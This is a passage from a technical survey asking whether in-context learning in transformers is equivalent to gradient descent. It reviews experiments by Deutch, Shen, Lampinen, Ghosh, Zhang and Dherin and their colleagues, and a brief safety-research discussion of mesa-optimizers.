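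| Average | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The completely untrained model scored at least as high as the trained one on output similarity for every dataset except CB. The model with trained embeddings scored higher still, again except on CB. Its attention layers were random, so its output similarity probably came from the words in the examples and the network's architecture.

The map-change similarity results are more favourable to Dai and colleagues. The trained model scored highest on SST2, SST5 and Subj, almost the same as the untrained model on CB, and lowest on MR. It led by a large margin only on SST5, where it scored 0.31 and neither of the others exceeded 0.05. On SST2 and Subj, the gaps were not much larger than the spreads.

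Deutch and colleagues summarize these results by saying that untrained models achieve similarity scores "at least as good as trained ones". That is fair for output similarity but not for map-change similarity, where the trained model's average was about 1.5 times that of the completely untrained model. When presenting the baselines, they limit the claim to output similarity.

This comparison omits AGNews, the dataset on which the trained model scored highest on both measures (0.18 and 0.50), which may have made the trained model look worse. In an earlier version of the paper, Deutch and colleagues describe AGNews as problematic because its articles are probably too long for the model's context window. They also warn that results on CB are less reliable because the dataset is very small. CB is the only dataset on which the trained model clearly scored higher than the untrained one on output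 similarity.

Their scores cover only the two cosine measures. An untrained baseline would also have been useful for Dai and colleagues' comparison of token rankings. Recall would be harder to test this way, since an untrained model makes few meaningful corrections.

Output similarity can't be used as evidence of a learned algorithm, because untrained models, which don't have one, get the same score. But a cosine of 0.09 could have different causes in trained and untrained models, since their internal vectors may be arranged quite differently. Deutch and colleagues add that both measures assume a particular correspondence in every layer, so low scores don't rule out a looser relationship.

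### Layer causality

The second half of their argument would apply even if the measurements had been flawless. In a forward pass, a layer's output depends only on earlier layers, a restriction that Deutch and colleagues call layer causality. In fine-tuning, the change to a layer also depends on later layers, because back-propagation works backwards from the error at the end of the network.

A network with two layers of one weight each shows why later layers matter. The first layer turns the input $x=1$ into $h=w_1x$, and the second outputs $w_2h$. If $w_1=1$, the target is 3, and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for the first weight is $(w_2h-3)\,w_2x$.

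| Later weight $w_2$ | First layer's output $h$ | Final output | Gradient for $w_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| −2 | 1 | −2 | 10 |

Gradient descent raises $w_1$ in the first case and lowers it in the second. But the first layer receives the same input and produces the same output in both cases, so nothing in its own computation indicates whether $w_1$ should rise or fall.

This is a problem for Dai and colleagues' analogy, in which the value vectors of the example tokens correspond to the error signals of fine-tuning. A layer computes its value vectors from the outputs of earlier layers, whereas the error signals are derived from the error in the last layer's output.

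One possible answer is that pretraining could build some information about later weights into earlier layers, since those weights stay the same from prompt to prompt. In the small network, a first layer that contained a copy of $w_2$ could compute the right gradient from the input and the target. Deutch and colleagues think this is unlikely in a real model, because a layer that could already estimate the last layer's error would be a better predictor than the last layer.

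Layer causality doesn't rule out all back-propagation inside a forward pass. *Trainable Transformer in Transformer* (2023) set out to build transformers, with a few structural changes, that run gradient descent on a smaller transformer inside them. The large model's layers can carry out the small model's forward pass and then its backward pass without breaking layer causality. This is an expressivity claim about an unusually elaborate implicit model, and a model can't contain a full copy of itself in the same way. Deutch and colleagues call such constructions elegant and accept that they can't rule them out, but expect training to find something simpler.

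### Gradient descent one layer at a time

If ordinary fine-tuning uses information that a forward pass lacks, fine-tuning without that information should resemble in-context learning more closely. Deutch and colleagues tested this with layer-causal gradient descent, a variant meant to change ordinary gradient descent only as much as needed to make each layer's update independent of the layers above it.

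Ordinary fine-tuning measures the error of one prediction, which the model makes after its last layer. The layer-causal version makes a prediction at every layer. It takes the vector that the layer's attention has produced and applies the operation the model normally reserves for its final output, which turns a vector into a score for each word in the vocabulary. Earlier work on early exit, in which a model stops partway and answers from an intermediate layer, had found that such predictions are often reasonably good. For the token at position $i$, the loss adds up the errors of all $L$ layers:

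$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathrm{CE}\big(U(\hat h_i^{\ell}),\,e_{i+1}\big),$$

$$\hat h_i^{\ell}=\mathrm{Attn}\big(W_V\,\mathrm{SG}(X^{\ell}),\;W_K\,\mathrm{SG}(X^{\ell}),\;\mathrm{SG}(q_i^{\ell})\big).$$

Here $U$ turns a vector into word scores, $e_{i+1}$ marks the word that comes next, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the layer gives that word. If an early layer gives it a probability of 0.1 and a late one gives it 0.5, their losses are 2.3 and 0.7.

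SG (stop-gradient) leaves a vector unchanged in the forward pass but makes back-propagation treat it as a constant. The error at layer 10 therefore changes only that layer's key and value matrices. The method takes a step after each token, so, like prompting, it can depend on the order of the examples.

In the two-weight network, the first layer's loss would compare its output of 1 with the target of 3, giving a gradient of −2 regardless of the later weight, $w_2$. This happens to equal the true gradient when $w_2=2$, but it has the wrong sign when $w_2=-2$. The method is therefore a different way of training a network, and it doesn't always work well.

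The method also doesn't fully account for what a forward pass could do, because it differentiates through the softmax within each layer. Deutch and colleagues chose this for simplicity, although they doubt that a single attention layer could compute that derivative.

They compared both versions of gradient descent with in-context learning in the trained model, with these results.

| | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | AGNews | CB | Average |
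|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Output similarity** | | | | | | | |
| Ordinary gradient descent | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.102 |
| Layer-causal | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.167 |
| **Map-change similarity** | | | | | | | |
| Ordinary gradient descent | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.267 |
| Layer-causal | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.336 |

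The layer-causal version scored higher on both measures for every dataset except AGNews, where it scored lower on both. The averages are still low. A cosine of 0.336 corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees, and 0.167 to about 80. The squared cosine is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, so even with the better score, only about 11 per cent of the change that prompting makes, measured by squared length, lies along the vector it is compared with.

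One might suspect that the layer-causal method does well because it approximates ordinary gradient descent. Deutch and colleagues checked this by measuring the cosine $\alpha$ between the changes that the two methods make to the attention scores. If $u$ is the layer-causal change, $v$ the ordinary one and $g$ the change due to prompting, all scaled to length one, then

$$u=\alpha v+\beta w,\qquad g\cdot u=\alpha\,(g\cdot v)+\beta\,(g\cdot w),$$

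where $w$ is perpendicular to $v$. The term $\alpha\,(g\cdot v)$ is the part of the layer-causal score that comes from its resemblance to ordinary gradient descent. They found that $\alpha$ was only about 0.1 on most datasets. With the average scores above, this part comes to about 0.03 out of 0.336. Two training methods that have little to do with each other thus both show some similarity to in-context learning, which makes it harder to argue that either of them is what the model does.

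The results for individual layers only partly fit the layer-causality argument. Early layers have the most layers above them, so ordinary gradient descent should be at its greatest disadvantage there, and the two methods should become more alike in later layers. In the first half of the network, the layer-causal version scored higher on map changes in almost every layer. But ordinary gradient descent was well ahead from layer 12 to layer 17. Deutch and colleagues could not tell whether this was a real advantage or a consequence of how simple their method is.

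#### Whether the improvement comes from layer causality

The layer-causal version has larger gradients, particularly in the early layers, because each layer has its own loss. In ordinary back-propagation, a gradient usually weakens as it passes down through the network. The larger changes in the early layers may build up through the network and affect the scores for reasons unrelated to layer causality. Deutch and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to later work.

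Deutch et al. did examine how gradient size affects the original comparison of attention scores. The layer-causal version does much worse on that comparison than ordinary gradient descent, averaging 0.283 against 0.435. When they capped the gradients at a hand-picked value on Subj, the layer-causal score rose from 0.27 to 0.42, not far below the 0.49 of ordinary gradient descent. This agrees with their complaint that the original comparison penalizes large changes. It also means that step size can change some of these scores more than the choice of algorithm does.

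The learning rates came from Dai and colleagues, who had chosen them for ordinary fine-tuning. This probably put the layer-causal version at a disadvantage, and tuning them might improve its scores. All the results come from one model with 1.3 billion weights, run with three random seeds. The project took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, so extending it to other models would not have taken much computing time.

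A more serious gap is that the table of untrained models covers only ordinary gradient descent. Deutch and colleagues point out that the layer-causal version, run on a trained model, beats all the untrained scores on map changes and most of them on outputs. But this comparison changes the training method as well as the model. An untrained model might also score higher under layer-causal gradient descent, in which case the improvement would be open to the same objection they raised against Dai and colleagues.

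### Later comparisons

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Behaves as a Greedy Layer-Wise Gradient Descent Algorithm*, reached a similar idea from theory. A greedy layer-wise algorithm trains each layer in turn without regard to later layers, much as the layer-causal version does. They argue that in-context learning in a single linearized attention layer equals one step of gradient descent on a specific dataset, and that in a multi-layer model it resembles greedy training. They also extend the argument to models like GPT, in which a token can attend only to earlier ones.

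Their one-layer result needs no assumptions about the model's weights, so it is more general than von Oswald and colleagues' construction. But it also holds for random weights, a limitation it shares with Dai and colleagues' identity.

Dai and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, and later researchers do not seem to have adopted the untrained baselines. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, cite Deutch and colleagues as evidence that the link with gradient descent is weak, and compare models by their answers instead of their internal vectors. They gave three language models and two simple classifiers the same examples. One classifier was logistic regression, a linear method they use to represent gradient descent. The other, k-nearest neighbours, takes a majority vote among the labels of the examples closest to the query.

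On average, the language models' answers agreed slightly more with nearest neighbours than with logistic regression, and the agreement depended on how relevant the examples were to the query. With ten examples on AGNews, both classifiers and all three language models were right 88 or 89 per cent of the time. On SST2, the classifiers were right 72 and 73 per cent of the time and the language models at least 90 per cent. Narnoli and Surdeanu suggest that, when the examples help little, language models rely on what they learned in training, which the classifiers can't do.

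Agreement between answers has much the same weakness as Dai and colleagues' recall score. Two methods that are both right on 88 per cent of articles must agree on at least 76 per cent of them, however they work. Nearest neighbours also isn't fully distinct from gradient descent, since a version that weights the examples by similarity is close to kernel smoothing, which is also one step of functional gradient descent from zero. Narnoli and Surdeanu caution that a nonlinear classifier trained by gradient descent might give different results.

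Researchers still compare the directions in which prompting and training move a model. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) studies prompts in which every example carries a score. It reports that these prompts shift a model's output probabilities in similar directions to fine-tuning with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that makes high-scoring answers more likely. Any two methods that respond to the scores should produce somewhat similar shifts. A result like this would be more convincing if the similarity were clearly greater than in a model that can't learn from its prompt, or than with another method of training on the same scores.

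### Two meanings of gradient descent

Deutch and colleagues end by separating Dai and colleagues' claim, which is about the transformer's own weights, from the claims about small implicit models that follow von Oswald and colleagues' work. Layer causality is an obstacle only to Dai and colleagues' claim. For a linear model with weight $w$, the gradient on an example is $(wx-y)\,x$. Computing it requires only the input, the target and the current prediction, and von Oswald and colleagues' hand-built layer can get all three from its own weights and the tokens that reach it. Each further layer takes another step from where the previous one stopped and needs no information from later layers.

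The untrained baselines don't count for or against the claims about implicit models either, because they test whether prompting resembles fine-tuning the whole model. A language model could fail all of Deutch and colleagues' comparisons and still use gradient descent to fit a small regression to the numbers in its prompt. And proving that it can do this would not support the idea that "sea otter => loutre de mer" in a prompt acts on the model as a fine-tuning example would.

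## Order sensitivity and direct comparisons in pretrained language models

Shen and colleagues tested that idea directly by fine-tuning LLaMA on a few examples, putting the same examples in the prompt of an unchanged copy, and comparing the answers. They found clear differences. They also argued that one could rule out exact equivalence without fine-tuning anything, because language models respond to the order of their examples and ordinary gradient descent does not.

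### The argument from order

Full-batch gradient descent averages the error over all the examples before each step, and an average is the same in any order. Let $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ be two orders of the same examples. If an algorithm is equivalent to in-context learning in the sense defined earlier, with equal outputs for every query $x$, then

$$M_{\Theta_0}(\sigma_A\circ x)-M_{\Theta_0}(\sigma_B\circ x)=M_{\Theta_{\sigma_A}}(x)-M_{\Theta_{\sigma_B}}(x).$$

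The left side of the equation is the change in the model's output from reordering the prompt, and the right side is the change from reordering the training examples. Shen and colleagues prove the equation by writing out the definition for each order and subtracting one from the other.

With full-batch gradient descent, the right side is zero. A language model equivalent to it would have to give "fromage" exactly the same probability whichever translation pair came first. Earlier studies had found that order does affect the predictions of real language models, and Shen and colleagues confirmed this. The argument also applies to gradient descent on an implicit model, as long as each step averages over all the examples.

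Shen and colleagues add that order sensitivity is easy to see from the architecture, since each token in a model like GPT draws only on the tokens before it. But this restriction alone does not make the output depend on the order of the examples. The query comes last and can attend to every example, so a single attention layer that sums over the examples without using their positions gives the same result in any order.

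Order begins to matter with a second layer. For example, von Oswald and colleagues' hand-built layer can be given the examples (1, 2) and (2, 5), the query 3 and a step size of 0.1. If the examples can all attend to each other, two layers take two ordinary gradient steps and predict 3.15. If each example can attend only to itself and earlier ones, two layers with the same weights predict 3.225 in this order and 3.21 in the reverse order. The network no longer performs exact gradient descent, as the theorem requires, but still approximates it.

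The theorem concerns exact equality, but it is more useful to know how much order matters. Suppose a model gives "fromage" a probability of 90 per cent with one order and 70 per cent with the other. A method that ignores order must give the same figure for both, and the best single figure is 80 per cent, which is wrong by 10 points each time. In general, if two orders lead to outputs that differ by $\delta$, any such method misses at least one of them by $\delta/2$ or more. Order sensitivity therefore sets a minimum error for full-batch gradient descent as a description of the model. If that minimum is small, order sensitivity does not rule out an approximate version of the claim.

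The argument also applies to the main alternatives to gradient descent, because ridge regression, iterative Newton and the weighted average over training tasks all give the same answer whatever the order of the examples. A language model whose predictions depend on that order is not exactly equivalent to any of them, so this test can't show which of them comes closest.

### Gradient descent that depends on order

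Deutch and colleagues reject the strong correspondence for other reasons, but they don't accept this argument. They reply that taking gradient steps on one example at a time, as Dai and colleagues did, easily removes the discrepancy. The result then depends on the order of the examples, as it does in Akyürek and colleagues' construction.

Shen and colleagues had considered this possibility and tested stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, whose results can depend on order. SGD takes each step on one example or a small batch, and Adam also adapts the step size for each weight. The researchers gave LLaMA eight news articles from AGNews in ten random orders, out of 40,320 possible ones. They measured how much the probability of each word in the vocabulary varied across the orders, then combined the results. In-context learning was much more sensitive to order than SGD or Adam. The difference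 persisted with batches of one, two and four examples, and in two other models, Qwen-7B and GPT-J.

However, they trained for 200 epochs (passes through the examples) and measured sensitivity only every 20 epochs. Repeated passes can erase the effect of order. Suppose a linear model with two weights, both starting at 0, learns from example A, with input (1, 0) and target 1, and example B, with input (1, 1) and target 2. The correct weights are both 1. If each update is just large enough to fit its example exactly, the predictions for the query (0, 1) are as follows.

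| Passes through the examples | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 1 |

The gap halves with every pass. Shen and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning became less sensitive to order as training went on. Dai and colleagues' version makes only one pass, when order may matter most, so this experiment doesn't refute it.

A single pass would not establish equivalence either, because two methods can be equally sensitive to order and still disagree about which orders raise the probability of a given word. The theorem requires the outputs to change in the same way for every pair of orders, but Shen and colleagues compared only the overall amount of variation. A better test would be to fine-tune the model once in each order and check whether the orders that help prompting also help fine-tuning.

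### Fine-tuning LLaMA on the same examples

For their main comparison, Shen and colleagues used the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA and four classification datasets. Dai and colleagues had also used three of these, AGNews, SST-2 and CB. In the fourth, RTE, the task is to decide whether one statement follows from another. Each prompt contained one, two, four or eight examples. Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the same examples for 200 epochs, tried four learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.0005, and calculated the loss only on the labels.

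In one set of runs, they updated the whole model. In others, they tried to imitate gradient descent on an implicit model by updating only the value matrix $W_V$ of one layer. They chose that layer at random from either the middle of the network (layers 16 to 20) or the end (29 to 32). They picked the value matrix because von Oswald and colleagues' construction stores the implicit model's starting weight there, and the late layers because of Akyürek and colleagues' probing results.

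They compared accuracy and two measures of the probabilities behind the answers. The first, token overlap, is the share of words that two models' lists of the ten most probable next words have in common. The second also takes account of the probabilities. If $O$ is the set of shared words, and the two models give word $t$ the probabilities $p_1(t)$ and $p_2(t)$, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_{t\in O}p_1(t)\,p_2(t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t\in O}p_1(t)^2\;\sum_{t\in O}p_2(t)^2\;\big(10-|O|\big)}},$$

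with the last factor replaced by 1 if the lists share all ten words. Two lists that share five words, with matching probabilities, score 0.45.

This second measure is always 0.33 when the lists share only one word, even if one model gives that word a probability of 90 per cent and the other gives it 1 per cent. The number of shared words therefore strongly influences both measures.

As a baseline, Shen and colleagues measured how well the prompted model agreed with itself when the same examples were reordered. On AGNews with four examples, the two orderings agreed much better than the prompted model did with any of the fine-tuned ones, and the other datasets showed similar gaps. Prompting and fine-tuning therefore differed by more than the effect of order. This is stronger evidence than the theorem against an approximate equivalence between in-context learning and this kind of fine-tuning.

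Shen and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with one another, and the results weaken their conclusion. Except early in training, most pairs of models that differed in learning rate or number of epochs had little overlap. In one pair, for example, one model was trained for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001 and the other for 200 epochs at 0.00001. The researchers take this low overlap as a sign of how drastically gradient descent changes a model. But if two runs of gradient descent differ this much, a low overlap with in-context learning shows only that the chosen settings don't match it, and other settings might.

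#### Accuracy with few examples

In most of the tests, prompting was more accurate than fine-tuning and improved faster as the number of examples grew. Fine-tuning needed many more examples to reach similar accuracy.

| Examples used for fine-tuning | AGNews | SST-2 | CB | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 512 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

With eight examples, the fine-tuned model did no better than chance on SST-2 and RTE, which have two labels each. An answer counted as correct only if the right label was more probable than every other word in the vocabulary, so some of the wrong answers may not have been labels. Shen and colleagues report that fine-tuning on 512 examples reached about the same accuracy as prompting with far fewer. They couldn't fit 512 examples in a prompt because LLaMA's context window was too small.

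Their explanation is that gradient descent overfits when it has only a few examples, whereas a prompted model probably recognises the task and draws on what it already knows about it. Eight articles give a model little from which to learn the difference between business and technology news, but they are enough to show that the answer should be one of four topics. The result fits the Bayesian account but doesn't specifically support it, because any method that made better use of LLaMA's existing knowledge would also do well.

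With a single example, by contrast, at least one version of fine-tuning was about as accurate as prompting on every dataset. Shen and colleagues give three reasons not to treat this as equivalence. The best-matching version differed from dataset to dataset, the output probabilities still differed sharply, and prompting usually gained more than fine-tuning from a second example. The second reason is the most convincing, because order can't explain the difference in probabilities when there is only one example.

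On AGNews with eight examples, Shen and colleagues found gaps of similar size in three models other than LLaMA, the smallest of which had 1.5 billion weights.

#### Whether they tested the right gradient descent

The number of epochs is the most obvious problem with the design. Shen and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, while Dai and colleagues used one, so the model saw each example 200 times as often, enough for it to memorize all eight. They chose 200 to make sure that training converged, which is reasonable for testing fine-tuning as people normally use it, but overfitting after 200 passes is not evidence about the effect of one pass.

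The two groups also updated different weights. Dai and colleagues changed the key and value matrices in every layer, whereas Shen and colleagues changed either the whole model or the value matrix of one layer. The experiments by Shen and colleagues therefore refute several versions of the equivalence claim but do not directly test the one Dai and colleagues proposed.

The tests of an implicit model are the least conclusive. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't search every part of the model. Even if an implicit model had to occupy whole layers, a 32-layer network would offer more than four billion combinations. The tests also used a different loss from the one in von Oswald and colleagues' hand-built layer, which a wider search would not fix. The gradient step in that layer reduces the squared error of a small regression, and the result appears in the tokens. Shen and colleagues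 instead adjusted $W_V$ to reduce the whole language model's error on the labels. The two losses have different gradients, so even a model that contained the hand-built layer might have failed this test.

### What a model can infer from new information

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same new facts either in its prompt or through finetuning, then tested what it could infer from them. They used "in-context learning" in a broader sense than usual, because their prompts contained statements of fact instead of worked examples of a task. The strong correspondence should still apply, since Dai and colleagues' algebra doesn't distinguish between statements of fact and worked examples.

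The first test concerned the "reversal curse", an earlier finding that models fine-tuned on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". The data described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For one group of celebrities, the training data always gave the name before the description. The test then gave the description and asked the model to choose among four names. The model was right almost every time with the whole dataset in its prompt, but almost never after fine-tuning on the same data.

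The fine-tuned model scored near zero, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so a failure to learn the reversed facts can't fully explain its score. A second group of celebrities appeared in both orders, so their names sometimes came at the end of a sentence. Lampinen and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model always chose names it had been trained to produce at the end of a sentence, whatever the question was. Its score therefore partly reflects which wrong answers were offered, but the prompted model was given the same options and had no such difficulty.

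A single linear layer shows how this asymmetry can arise. Let perpendicular vectors $n$ and $d$, each of length one, represent a name and a description. Training the layer to return $d$ when it receives $n$ adds a multiple of $dn^{\top}$ to its weights. Applied to $n$, this matrix returns $d$, but applied to $d$ it returns

$$dn^{\top}d=(n\cdot d)\,d=0.$$

If the sentence is in the prompt instead, both vectors are still available, and attention can match the description and copy the name beside it. Real models are far more complicated, but the example illustrates why a gradient step towards one prediction doesn't necessarily help with the reverse prediction.

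The other tests used invented words, so the model couldn't rely on facts from pretraining. For example, it had to infer that all troff are yomp from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". Fine-tuning did better than chance on these syllogisms, and prompting did much better. Prompting also had an advantage, though a smaller one, on reversed comparisons. For example, the model read that femp are more dangerous than glon, then had to judge whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp.

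Lampinen and colleagues then built a larger set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, again with invented names, and spread them over 2,200 short documents. On this dataset, prompting was only moderately better than fine-tuning overall. When training gave only a category's parent category, neither method inferred much about it. Fine-tuning also did better than chance on reversals, probably because other facts pointed to the same answer. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings can associate eagles with birds without reversing the first statement.

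Prompting's advantage also depended on the model and the wording. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, prompting became much less accurate. With a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, prompting did worse than fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. They tested only this family of models, so the exact pattern may not carry over to others.

Fine-tuning worked better when the training set also included rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the facts, written by a language model. Fine-tuning on this larger set often matched or beat prompting. The weights can therefore hold the reversed facts, but gradient descent on the original sentences doesn't reliably put them there. This counts against a simple form of the strong correspondence, in which prompting has the same effect as gradient descent on the text of the prompt.

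#### Syntax without meaning

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) found a less one-sided result in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They used artificial languages whose strings follow a random grammar. In one language, a symbol turns into either "3 1" or "1 2 3" with equal probability, and further rules combine these pieces into longer strings. The strings have no meaning, so a model can't recognise a familiar task as it might with film reviews.

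Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 1,024 example strings. A model that reads the examples in its prompt and a model that has trained on them may give a string different probabilities for reasons unrelated to the grammar. They therefore measured how well each method separated grammatical strings from similar ungrammatical ones, which they made by adding, deleting or replacing a few symbols. A model that has learned the grammar should give the grammatical strings higher probabilities.

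Fine-tuning was generally better on new strings from the same language, though prompting came close in some models. On different languages, the two methods performed equally well, but both did well only when the new language resembled the original. Prompting performance also varied more with the model and with the symbols that made up the language. Lampinen and colleagues, by contrast, found that prompting did better, perhaps because looking up a fact in a prompt is easier than working out a grammar from it.

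Ghosh and colleagues also measured the correlation between the probabilities that the two methods gave to strings. The methods were similar when both had only partly learned the language, but diverged as they became more proficient. The early agreement is weak evidence for a shared algorithm, because any method might first pick up simple patterns, such as which digits often occur together. The later divergence is harder to reconcile with equivalence. However, Ghosh and colleagues gave each method its best number of passes or repetitions, so they didn't look for the version of gradient descent that best imitated prompting.

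### Training a model so that a gradient step imitates a prompt

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, did look for a closer match, but they adjusted the model instead of the algorithm. They tried to find weights $\theta$ for which one gradient step on a passage $c$ has the same effect as putting the passage in the prompt. With $q$ as a question about the passage, their training objective is

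$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{(c,q)} D\Big(P_{\theta_B}(\cdot\mid c,q)\;\Big\|\;P_{\theta-\eta\nabla L(c,\theta)}(\cdot\mid q)\Big)+\lambda L_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta).$$

The first distribution comes from an unchanged model with weights $\theta_B$, prompted with both the passage and the question. The second comes from the model in training, which takes one gradient step on the passage and is then prompted with only the question. $D$ measures how far apart the two distributions are, and the last term keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text. For example, after one step on "Bob works at Best Buy", the model should be able to answer whether Bob works at an electronics store. The objective is close to Shen and colleagues' definition of equivalence, with a gradient step as the algorithm, but it penalizes differences between the distributions instead of requiring them to be equal.

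Zhang and colleagues applied this training to the one-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2. Two of their tasks were SQuAD, in which the model answers questions about short passages, and WikiText, in which it continues a Wikipedia article. They also tried LoRA, a method that restricts weight changes to low-rank matrices.

| Method | SQuAD accuracy (%) | WikiText accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, before the special training | 47.3 | 29.1 |
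| One gradient step, after the special training | 58.6 | 37.2 |
| The same, with LoRA for the gradient step | 72.0 | 38.3 |
| Passage in the prompt | 87.7 | 43.0 |

Without LoRA, the special training closed about 28 per cent of the gap between a gradient step and a prompt on SQuAD, and about 58 per cent on WikiText. These figures come from a variant that used the correct answers as targets, but targets from the prompted model gave nearly the same results. The training also improved performance on the reversal curse, though reversed descriptions remained harder than those in the original direction.

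The first and last rows are the most relevant to the strong correspondence. Before the special training, a gradient step on a passage helped far less than putting the passage in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested only one learning rate and a single step in these runs, so a different version of gradient descent might have come closer. But they had to retrain the model to bring the two methods closer together, and even then a large gap remained on SQuAD.

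The training also didn't teach the model a general way of learning from gradients. After training on WikiText, the model gained less than one percentage point on SQuAD, which is within the margin of error. The training worked less well when the model was updated on several passages at once. A model trained for single passages scored 57.2 per cent after an update on one SQuAD passage but 39.6 per cent after an update on sixteen, below the 42.6 per cent of the model without the special training. Training with sixteen passages at a time raised the sixteen-passage score only to 46.6 per cent.

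Von Oswald and colleagues showed that some weights make a forward pass act like a gradient step, and Zhang and colleagues conversely found weights that make a gradient step act somewhat more like a prompt. The existence of either kind of weights doesn't show whether ordinary pretraining finds them, but the untreated Llama model's scores suggest that it doesn't find the kind Zhang and colleagues found.

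### A learned optimizer inside GPT

Some AI safety researchers were interested in the gradient-descent claim because it might show that GPT contained a mesa-optimizer, their term for a trained model that itself performs optimization, with an objective other than the one used to train it. OpenAI trained GPT to predict text, so if GPT also learned to run gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, it would have acquired an optimizer that nobody designed.

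Blaine, who runs AI Safety Tokyo, examined the evidence in *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* (2023), a post on the Alignment Forum. Blaine first read von Oswald and colleagues' abstract as a discovery about GPT, then was disappointed that the experiments mostly involved small transformers trained on regression. Blaine had hoped for such a discovery because it would help explain in-context learning, let researchers study which functions GPT optimizes, and give them a real mesa-optimizer that was powerful without threatening humanity.

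The same reading affected at least one other argument about AI risk. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* argues that training should rarely discover optimization algorithms that run in loops. In the introduction, the writer describes first thinking that a paper on gradient descent in transformers had refuted this, then deciding that it hadn't, because the result concerned simplified one-layer transformers and very particular problems.

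Blaine mainly objects that the regression problems leave out what is difficult about ordinary prompts. A list of input-output pairs fully specifies a regression problem. The question "What is the capital of Germany?" has several plausible continuations, including another quiz question, and GPT already learned the answer during training. Examples such as "What is the capital of France? Paris" mainly show which kind of continuation to produce. To use gradient descent here, a model would first have to turn the text into a mathematical problem with a loss, and neither von Oswald and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues explain how GPT would do that.

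The post is less persuasive about the toy models. Blaine plays down the one-layer result, arguing that a linear transformer is equivalent to a single matrix multiplication. That is true for a fixed set of examples, but the layer computes a new matrix from every prompt, which lets it learn from the examples. Blaine also suspected that GD++ fitted the deeper networks only because it had adjustable parameters. Later theorems by Ahn, Vladymyrov and their colleagues gave GD++ a better theoretical basis.

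Blaine was more critical of Dai and colleagues. He pointed out that several of the similarities they list between prompting and fine-tuning, such as the order of the examples, were choices they had made in setting up the comparison. He also complained that they never identify the function their supposed gradients belong to: "The important part of gradient descent is not the descent, but the gradients." Without such a function, a mesa-optimizer has no objective to pursue.

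Von Oswald and colleagues' mechanism would be a modest kind of mesa-optimizer even if it were confirmed in GPT. Its objective would be to fit the examples in one prompt, and its implicit model would disappear at the end of the forward pass. Blaine suggested checking for the mechanism by searching GPT's weight matrices for any that satisfy the constraints of the hand-built layer.

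## Rewriting a prompt exactly as a change of weights

For any single query, some change of weights almost always reproduces a prompt's effect, although fine-tuning on the examples in the prompt does not reliably do so. In *Learning without training* (July 2025), Dherin, Munn and colleagues at Google Research gave an exact formula for such a change, and they have since extended it. Unlike most of the earlier theorems, the formula does not require linear attention or specially chosen weights, but it has to be recomputed for every query.

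### The formula

In each block of a transformer, an attention layer passes its output to a feed-forward network, or MLP. The MLP first multiplies its input $z$ by a matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$. The rest of its computation depends on $z$ only through $Wz+b$.

Let $z_C$ be the attention layer's output at the query token with the full prompt, and let $z$ be its output when part of the prompt, such as the examples, is missing. Dherin and colleagues change the MLP's first matrix by

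$$\Delta W=\frac{W(z_C-z)\,z^{\top}}{\lVert z\rVert^2}.$$

Since $z^{\top}z=\lVert z\rVert^2$, the changed matrix gives

$$(W+\Delta W)\,z=Wz+W(z_C-z)=Wz_C .$$

The rest of the MLP therefore receives the same input as it would with the full prompt, so it returns the same output. The proof requires only that $z$ is not zero.

Suppose $W$ is the identity matrix, and the attention layer's output is $(1,0)$ without the examples and $(1,1)$ with them. The difference is $(0,1)$, so

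$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad (W+\Delta W)\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The change has rank one because it is the product of one column and one row. A rank-one change is always enough to correct a matrix's output for a single input, so the low rank is not a discovery about transformers.

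Many other changes would work equally well for this query but could give very different results for others. The right-hand column of $\Delta W$ multiplies the zero in $(1,0)$, so it could contain anything. If we put a 5 in the lower right corner, the result for $(1,0)$ would still be exact, but the input $(0,1)$ would produce $(0,6)$. Dherin and colleagues pick the change with the smallest sum of squared entries, which they prove is unique. It leaves the matrix's output unchanged for any input perpendicular to $z$.

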